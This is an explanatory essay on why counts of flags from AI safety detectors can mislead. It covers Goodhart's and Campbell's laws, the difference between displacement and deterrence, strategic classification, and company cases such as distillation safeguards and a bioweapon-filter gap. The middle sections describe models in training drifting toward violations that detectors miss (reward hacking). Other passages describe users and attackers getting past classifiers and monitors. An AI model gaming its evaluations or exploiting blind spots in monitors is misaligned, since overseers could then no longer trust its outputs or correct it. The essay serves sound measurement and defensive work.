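# How people adapt to automated detectors, and what counts of detected violations can show about unsafe AI outputs

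## Detectors, counts of violations and Goodhart's law

AI companies and online platforms run automated detectors that label whether a request, output, post or account breaks a rule. The companies act on these labels, and some publish how often they did so. The published number can fall while unsafe behaviour continues, because some people stop doing what the detector blocks but others carry on in a form that it catches less well. This can mislead readers, who often take the number as a measure of how much unsafe behaviour there is.

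Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Rivals sometimes do this without permission, and they especially want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates on the way to an answer. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning such rivals extracted by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It is unknown whether unauthorised copying fell by anything like that much. Anthropic measured extraction on its own platform, as the French site KultureGeek pointed out in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, and a fall there does not prove that the attackers gave up or that they are not using other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would fall whether attackers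 quit or got past the new filters unnoticed.

The same doubt would apply to a fall in the weekly number of requests that the filters block. People could have given up the behaviour (deterrence) or moved to another form, place or tool (displacement).

### What detectors are and what follows a flag

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic detects violations. The company mostly uses classifiers, which are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Each classifier looks for one kind of violation during a conversation, and several can run at once on what users type and what the model answers. To detect images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic instead compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a database of known material. Language models also grade Claude's answers in test conversations before a release, and people check the grading.

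Other detection happens after the fact. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns across an account. Its investigators also look for signs such as unusual spikes in activity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists a similar mix of measures: classifiers, changes to how the company trains its models, restrictions in the interface that software developers use, and investigations of coordinated attempts at distillation.

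Later review matters because some violations exist only across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis and looks harmless. It becomes part of an attack when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company could record the attack as one violation or as tens of thousands.

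A flag, the detector's positive label, can lead to several kinds of enforcement. Anthropic may add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Users may get a warning or lose their account. Companies also refer some cases to law enforcement. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Counts of blocks, bans and referrals therefore measure different things, and a company that starts warning people it used to ban will report fewer bans even if its users behave as before.

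### The basic quantities

A violation is an item that breaks the written rule, whether or not anything detects it. A flag may be right or wrong. Suppose that 100,000 requests reach a detector in a week, that 1,000 of them are violations, and that the detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 800 (true flags) | 200 (missed) | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 990 (false flags) | 98,010 | 99,000 |
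| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are violations, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violations that the detector flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. The detection count is 1,790, and more than half of these detections are false positives because harmless requests outnumber violations 99 to 1.

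The company running the detector sees only the bottom row. To fill in the rest, someone has to check a sample of the traffic, including requests that the detector passed, or run the detector on a set of items with trusted labels, called a calibration set. A detector's miss rate can't be calculated from its false positive rate, or the reverse. Anthropic put the false positive rate of its distillation safeguards below 0.1%, which helps estimate how often they block innocent customers but not how many distillation attempts they miss.

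### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A count like the 1,790 is useful as long as it rises and falls with the violations. Central banks relied on a similar relationship in the early 1970s. To control inflation, they targeted whichever measure of the money supply had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he had remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

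The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier but less precise. Goodhart's fits detectors better because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. Here, the regularity is that flags track violations, and it comes under pressure as soon as the company starts blocking what it flags, even if nobody has set a target for the count.

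The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar idea at about the same time, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. The claim about distorting those processes goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some improved the figure by not recording complaints. In others, burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the use of the figure distorted sentencing as well as the figure itself.

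### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways the relationship between a metric and a goal can break down. In their model, a regulator wants some goal G but can observe only a metric M, and permits whatever scores above a threshold on M. A company with a detector is in this position. It wants harmless traffic but observes only a score, and it lets through requests whose scores look harmless enough.

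Regressional Goodhart is the simplest case. If M equals G plus random error, selecting for a high M also selects for errors that raise M. With a detector, some of the requests that look cleanest are violations that it scored wrongly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but its size depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analysed the same model and found that normally distributed errors do little damage. Errors with a heavy enough tail, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, can produce a negative correlation between M and G among the top values of M. If a detector had such errors, the cleanest-looking requests would tend to be worse than those that look slightly less clean.

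In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship does not hold, as when a detector trained on short chat messages has to score long transcripts of an AI agent's work. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply instead of degrading gradually. Averages can hide the change. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of detectors for toxic posts, notes that text as a whole may drift only modestly while a detector becomes more likely to miss harmful content. In its tests, monitors aimed at safety-relevant changes detected shifts that a general measure of drift missed.

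Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. For example, if a company raises the score at which its detector flags a request, the number of flags drops but the number of violations stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims, such as a user who wants a forbidden output, learns what the detector blocks, and changes the request until it passes. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else in the metric. The other party sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then selects cases by the product of X and its own goal. Across all cases, this product may be uncorrelated with the other party's goal, as it is when X is independent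 of that goal and averages zero. Among the cases the regulator lets through, the correlation becomes positive, so the regulator's filter has already done part of the other party's selecting.

### Why the adversarial variant matters most here

Random error doesn't change in response to the detector, so a company can estimate it from a sample and correct for it. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat for that reason. A user who adapts moves violations to where the detector is weakest, and may move them again after each repair, so last month's estimate of recall may no longer hold. This is also why some developers run adaptive tests, in which the attackers know about the detector and change their attempts in response to it. In one such test, OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, they succeeded in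 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. This result is far better evidence about the safeguards than a fall in the number of blocks would be, though it covers only the attacks that OpenAI's test could generate.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms, by pushing cases into unfamiliar regions, exploiting ordinary error or changing what causes what. These mechanisms also operate without an adversary. Slang changes, new products bring new kinds of text, and engineers adjust thresholds for good reasons, so a fall in the number of flags is not evidence of evasion either.

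*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "regressional" category does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that its "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use. The second objection is a good one for detectors, because "adversarial" covers parties with different motives and different powers over the count. At least three of these parties matter here.

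### Users, models and the organisations that report

Users are the most obvious group to adapt to detectors. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research in which users had got around its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Over 30 days it found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not be certain whether they intended harm. Adapting to a detector does not prove bad intent, because a researcher whom a filter has wrongly blocked also has good reason to rephrase the question, and that can look like evasion.

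A model in training can also adapt to a detector, without intending to. Training strengthens whatever scores well. If the detector's verdict feeds into the score, a violation it misses scores as well as a harmless answer, and over many rounds the model may drift towards violations of that kind. Anthropic says that flagged outputs can lead it to update its reward models, the systems that score answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserved the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that actively manipulates its proxy. It judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this, but that judgement does not cover today's models, and the paper warned that its results might not hold once models became capable enough.

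*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a further distinction between what it calls the Goodhart and Campbell regimes. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the model shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, so wider coverage helps. In the Campbell regime, the model's own behaviour reduces what the evaluation effectively covers, and a developer can no longer count on added checks to keep up. The paper presents its claims about the move from one regime to the other as conjectures.

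The organisation that reports the number may have its own reason to distort it, which is easy to forget because the organisation is the regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model. To a government or the public, though, it is another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher who changes grades as a different case when the teacher is being judged. They call it a cobra effect when the regulator's own incentive produces the distortion, after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A safety team whose bonus depends on a low count would be in the same position. Goodhart saw this more generally in central banking, where authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim success.

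AI companies have incentives both to find fewer violations and to report more. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), so finding more violations costs money. But large totals of bans or referrals can look like diligence. The 200-odd police referrals came without a baseline, as Rijo noted, so a reader cannot tell whether they reflect more dangerous users, more users or a greater readiness to call the police.

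Crime statistics offer an older parallel. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* examined figures from Washington, D.C., for signs that political pressure had changed how police recorded crime. Campbell thought the evidence clearly showed that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police left some offences unrecorded and classified others as less serious.

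## What a count of detected violations is made of

Even if a company records every flag honestly, its count includes both violations and flagged harmless traffic. The number of violations it counts depends on which violations people attempt as well as on how many.

### The arithmetic of a count

Suppose a company sorts violations into forms, for example by topic or kind of task, so that each violation belongs to exactly one form. Write V₁ for the number of violations of the first form and r₁ for the detector's recall on it, and so on for the other forms. The first form then contributes V₁ × r₁ flags. If there are H harmless items and the false positive rate is f, they contribute H × f. The total number of flags, F, is therefore:

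F = (V₁ × r₁) + (V₂ × r₂) + … + (H × f)

This calculation is exact when the rates are the shares of items that the detector actually flagged in that period. If the rates are estimated on a calibration set, it gives the expected count, and the actual count may differ by chance. It also assumes that each flagged item counts once, but not every company counts that way. According to *Content actioned*, Meta's guide to its enforcement figures, removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post, while removing a whole Instagram post counts as one.

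The detector's overall recall is the average of r₁, r₂ and the rest, weighted by the number of violations of each form. Users determine those weights, so they can lower the detector's recall even if the detector doesn't change.

### One fall in flags, two explanations

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 conversations, 2,000 are violations. The detector catches 90% of the 1,600 violations of form A and 20% of the 400 of form B, which makes 1,440 + 80 = 1,520 correct flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 998 of the 998,000 harmless conversations, for a total of 2,518 flags.

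The middle column of the table shows what happens if 1,200 of the form-A violations move to form B. In the last column, none move, but about 933 form-A violations stop.

| | At the start | 1,200 move from A to B | About 933 of form A stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Form A violations | 1,600 | 400 | 667 |
| Form B violations | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| All violations | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,067 |
| Correct flags | 1,520 | 680 | 680 |
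| False flags | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| **All flags** | **2,518** | **1,678** | **1,678** |
| Recall | 76% | 34% | 64% |
| Missed violations | 480 | 1,320 | 387 |

The count falls by a third either way. Each violation that moves from A to B lowers the count by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 flags on average, and each one that stops lowers it by 0.9, so 1,200 moves lower the count as much as 933 stops. A mixture of 600 moves and about 467 stops also gives a count of 1,678, so nobody can tell displacement from deterrence by the total alone.

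The true range is wider still, because 680 correct flags would correspond to about 756 violations if all the remaining violations were of form A and 3,400 if they were all of form B. Violations could therefore have risen by 70% while flags fell by a third.

Checking whether flags are correct would not distinguish displacement from people stopping, because reviewers would find 680 real violations among the 1,678 flags in both cases. Sorting the correct flags by form would help, since displacement leaves 360 of form A and 320 of form B, while people stopping leaves 600 and 80. But this works only if the company already recognises form B and catches some of it. If recall on form B were zero, violations that moved there would disappear from the count just as if they had stopped, and only checking unflagged conversations could reveal the difference.

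### Traffic, coverage and easy targets

A count of detected violations can change even if nobody adapts to the detector. If usage doubles and people behave as before, flags double. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it withdrew the model from all users on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A monthly count of blocks on that model would probably have jumped between June and July because the model was available on more days in July.

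A violation is also counted only if the detector reads the traffic it occurs in. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that its own staff use, partly by sampling. One monitor reads a quarter of the exchanges in which common coding agents might take an impactful action. For some other internal traffic, the rate is 0.2%. A second stage then filters the flags. It cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true positives. Researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. Raising a sampling rate would produce more flags from the same behaviour, but people can't confirm more cases than they have time to read.

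Clumsy attacks can inflate a count because they are easy to detect. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the count spikes. The next month's count may fall sharply even if detection has improved. Copies of known material can also make up most of a count. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images.

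### Thresholds and rules

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. It had estimated that, excluding mass spam, one or two of every ten removals the month before might have been mistakes. It switched off some automated systems, raised the confidence threshold for others, and relied more on users to report less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that removals then fell across a range of policy areas. On Facebook, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

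Meta's estimates of prevalence, however, stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook they rose slightly for bullying and harassment, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and for violent and graphic content, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. So the fall in removals is not evidence that violations fell. The digital-rights organisation SMEX objected that readers cannot tell whether changes in the reported figures reflect users' behaviour or narrower enforcement, and that the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. This objection is clearly right about removals. It partly applies to prevalence too, because the estimate depends on how reviewers label a sample. Later in 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes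 in reviewers' training and workflows.

Anthropic moved a threshold the other way for Fable 5. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as testing a system by breaking into it; lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems; and benign uses, such as debugging. Anthropic aims to block the prohibited and high-risk groups. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the lower-risk group, and the company considers any blocks on benign requests likely false positives.

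With Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch, accepting that it would block many more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In the two-form example, suppose that a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% on form A and from 20% to 40% on form B, and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Correct flags rise from 1,520 to 1,680, and false flags from 998 to 4,990. The total rises from 2,518 to 6,670 even though people's behavior hasn't changed, and only 160 of the 4,152 extra flags are violations. The change may still be worthwhile if those 160 violations are dangerous enough.

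The safeguards also affected people who were only measuring the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to an older model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Refining the classifiers doesn't necessarily reduce false positives at first. A classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026, to close a gap found by outside researchers, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

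Rewriting the rules that a detector applies can have just as large an effect. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's "constitution", the set of rules it learns from, to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone who saw only the number of blocks could have mistaken the drop for a sharp fall in dangerous biology requests.

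Some changes in these counts come from software bugs. Meta reported that a bug had lowered one of its counts for organised hate in early 2025, and that another had briefly more than doubled its false positives later that year.

### From attempt to harm

A count also depends on the stage at which the detector intervenes. Someone tries to get an unsafe output, the model may produce it, someone may see or use it, and harm may follow. Fewer cases reach each successive stage.

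A blocked request is either a failed attempt or a false alarm. Anthropic explains that when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has given no unsafe answer, so the number of these blocks measures how often people made requests that the classifier blocked. A flag from a later review of transcripts concerns an answer that the model has already given. A company that adds blocks and flags together counts some unsafe outputs along with others that it prevented.

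Only violations that the detector misses can become unsafe outputs. In the two-form example, displacement raises the number of missed violations from 480 to 1,320 while flags fall by a third. If people stop instead, flags fall by the same amount, but missed violations drop to 387. Not every missed request gets an unsafe answer, since developers also train models to decline. But even if the model refused half of the missed requests, displacement would still raise unsafe outputs from 240 to 660.

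Social platforms often count only posts and accounts that existed before they were removed. Meta, for example, leaves out those it blocks at the moment of creation, and says that including them would probably add millions a day to its figures for spam and fake accounts. An AI company's count of blocked requests mostly covers outputs that never existed, so it makes little sense to compare it with Meta's count of removals.

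A removed post adds one to the count whether nobody saw it or thousands of people did. This is why Facebook (2019) preferred to measure the share of all views that fell on violating content, much as regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Views matter less for a private conversation with an AI model, where an answer may have only one reader. It matters more whether that person acts on the answer, and the company often can't observe that.

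Harm is even harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened anyway. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of what they did. An output can break the rule and provide almost no uplift. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the model identified several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including some from other developers, could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but comparing a model with other available tools is the right test of uplift.

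The severity of an output can also change over time. In a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output gets the lowest rating. A detection count would record one violation in both cases.

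### A search through 133 million unfiltered exchanges

Anthropic has had to work out what a set of flags meant after a gap in its own filter coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the detection count for this traffic was zero regardless of what anyone typed. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details.

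Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the people had written in that period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The remaining 62 were about 5% of the flagged transcripts. Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

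The raw figure of 1,197 would thus have been a very poor estimate of how many people wanted a weapon. The review is weaker evidence that nobody did. Staff read only the transcripts that the scan had flagged, so they could not tell how much it missed. Nor does a red-teaming label prove that the person making the requests didn't want a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would have looked like other red-teamers' requests. If 30 transcripts chosen at random from 378 include no problems, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for about 35 bad ones among the 378.

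Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more concerned that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones exist, and thezvi agreed that this was the right concern, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic before anyone notices.

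## Models of how people respond to a detector

The number of flags can fall by the same amount whether people switch to another form of a violation or give it up. Which they do depends on the options the detector leaves them. Researchers have modelled this choice mathematically since at least 2004, first for spam filters and later for loans and school admissions. They usually assume that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each option and pick the best one. Real people are less consistent, but the assumption lets researchers work out exactly when a user in the model will switch and when they will quit.

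### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier labels each email as spam or innocent, and Adversary gains a fixed amount whenever spam passes as innocent. Adversary can alter spam before Classifier sees it, but loses something with each change, for example because a reworded advertisement sells less. Adversary's best strategy is to find the changes that get an email through with the smallest total loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain.

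The experiments used a naive Bayes filter, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word in an email. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 innocent emails, the filter missed 94 of the spam emails before Adversary responded and all 481 afterward.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for how Adversary would respond. For each incoming email, it adds up the probabilities of the spam emails that Adversary would have turned into that email. This filter missed 93 spam emails and flagged no innocent ones. When Adversary could only swap words for synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spam emails and the ordinary filter missed 408.

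So a filter can regain much of its recall if its designers predict correctly how people will respond. The designers could do this in these experiments because each player knew the other's costs and payoffs, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. Adversary faced no penalty for getting caught and so never had a reason to stop sending spam, which means the experiments allowed for displacement but not deterrence.

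Most of the paper covers a single move by each player. When the game continued for many rounds, it never settled, and Classifier's performance alternated between two values. Adversary used words that the current filter counted as signs of legitimate email. The next filter counted them as signs of spam, so Adversary dropped them, and the filter after that counted them as legitimate again. Someone watching only the number of flags could have mistaken these swings for changes in the amount of spam, which was the same in every round.

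### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) generalised the problem to anyone who wants a favourable label. In one of its examples, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. This number predicts success until parents start buying books that nobody reads.

In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other player, Contestant, starts with an input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is the y with the highest value of

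f(y) − c(x, y),

which is the value of the label minus the cost of changing. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected contestant will change only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants the final label to match the truth about the original input, since a pupil with an attic full of unread books is the same pupil as before.

Jury therefore needs the classifier that does best after Contestant has responded to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently learn a classifier that performs arbitrarily close to the best when Contestant's costs of changing the input are "separable". Roughly, this means that each input has a value that doesn't depend on where Contestant starts, and the cost of moving to an input with a higher value is the difference between the two values.

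The solution is to raise the cut-off. Suppose that a school wants to admit pupils who score above 5, that each extra point costs a family 1, and that a family will pay up to 2 for a place. If the school publishes a cut-off of 5, everyone who started above 3 will get in. With a cut-off of 7, only those who started above 5 will. But a pupil with a true score of 6, who deserves a place, now has to pay for an extra point too. A company that lowers its threshold for blocking puts a similar burden on harmless users, who have to rephrase their requests or give up.

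Hardt and colleagues showed that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, unless another widely doubted equality between complexity classes holds.

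Knowing exactly how hard it is for people to change each feature a detector uses may matter less in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed roughly how hard it would be for a spammer to change each feature of a review. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the guesses were well off and the spammers changed little. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the test covers errors in those guesses but not people who respond differently than the model assumes.

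AI misuse also differs from school admissions because changing the input can change the harm. Someone who accepts a vaguer answer to get past a filter may be able to do less harm with that answer. The filter can therefore partly succeed by displacing misuse, even though displacement makes the count of detected violations misleading.

### When a user moves and when they quit

A misuser of an AI model usually faces a chance of detection, and may lose an account if caught. Suppose that a form of a violation is worth v to the user if it passes, costs c to prepare, and has a probability r of a flag, which costs the user L. For a typical user, r is the detector's recall on that form. The expected value of an attempt is

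(1 − r) × v − r × L − c.

The table applies this to one user, for whom a flag costs 5.

| Option | Worth if it passes | Cost to prepare | Chance of a flag | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original form | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Alternative form | 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Alternative form, with better detection | 7 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Quitting | – | – | – | 0 |

If the detector flags the alternative with probability 0.2, the user switches to it, because 3.6 is greater than 0. If the probability is 0.6, the user quits.

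In general, a form is worth trying only if r is below (v − c) / (v + L), which is 67% for the original form and 50% for the alternative. The detector deters the user only if recall reaches the limit on every form available to them. A single form with recall below its limit is enough to allow displacement. Raising recall on the original form from 90% to 99% would make no difference to this user, who has already stopped using it.

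People may also switch to another form while their original one is still worth using. Here the alternative becomes the better choice once recall on the original passes about 43%, although the original would still be better than quitting until recall reaches 67%. A user who switches at 43% lowers their chance of a flag per attempt from 43% to 20%, so flags fall by more than half while the number of attempts stays the same.

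Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, worked out a similar condition for applicants who can fake parts of an application. They added to strategic classification a probability of detection for each feature that applicants can fake and a penalty for those caught. In the simplest version, the total cost of faking is the cost of the fake itself plus the expected loss from detection. Applicants take the route with the lowest total cost if the gain is worth it. In one example, an applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and the penalty for getting caught is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the total cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant cheats. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Someone who wants a forbidden output from an AI model may have no such honest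 alternative, which leaves a choice between moving and quitting.

Applicants stop cheating only when no cheating route is still worthwhile, so a check on one route is more useful once the others have checks too. As a result, finding the best way to divide a capped amount of checking among routes is NP-hard when applicants have different but overlapping sets of routes.

Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection. If recall on the alternative form in the table stayed at 20%, the penalty for a flag would have to rise from 5 to 23 to make the user quit. But Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when everyone faces the same chance of detection, the checks deter only those who would lose most. A ban might deter someone who depends on an account for work but have little effect on someone with spare accounts. Heavy penalties also fall on people whom a detector flags by mistake. According to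 their analysis, an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer lighter penalties with more detection.

### Performative prediction

Companies retrain detectors on new data, and those data depend on the detector that was running when the data were collected. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of this loop. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

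Once a model with parameters θ is in use, it gives rise to data D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ), so that retraining on D(θ) gives back the same model.

A stable model and an optimal model can differ. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, and it makes the true chance only about 77%. It is less accurate about the coin's bias than the stable forecast, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Repeatedly retraining on the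 results would move the forecast from 83% toward 75%.

In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under two conditions. The error function must be smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat parts), and the data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The second condition is met if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

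Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast jumps between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is one half, which is always wrong by the same moderate amount. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Most detectors are used with a threshold. If people alternated between two forms of violation each month, and a company retrained its detector each month on the previous month's form, each new detector would do very well on old data but badly in use, and one with moderate recall on both forms would be better.

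Strategic classification is a special case of this theory, in which D(θ) consists of everyone's best responses. The classifier that Jury wants is the performatively optimal one. Retraining is a way to find a stable classifier instead, which can be far worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the gap between the two has no upper limit. Many violations may therefore still be getting through even when retraining has stopped changing a detector and the number of flags is steady.

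### Where the assumptions fail for AI misuse

Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the classifier, but AI companies don't publish their detectors. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called earlier researchers' assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead studied how much an adversary could learn about a classifier. People who are still learning may keep using a form that no longer works or abandon one that still does, so flags may take a while to reflect a change in the detector.

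Companies also can't observe what an output is worth to a user, which other tools that person could use, or how much losing an account would hurt. Because these differ between users, the same improvement in a detector could make one person quit and another switch to the alternative form. In the example above, a detector that flags the alternative form with probability 0.6 makes the user quit, but a user who valued that form at 20 instead of 7 would still expect to gain 4 from it.

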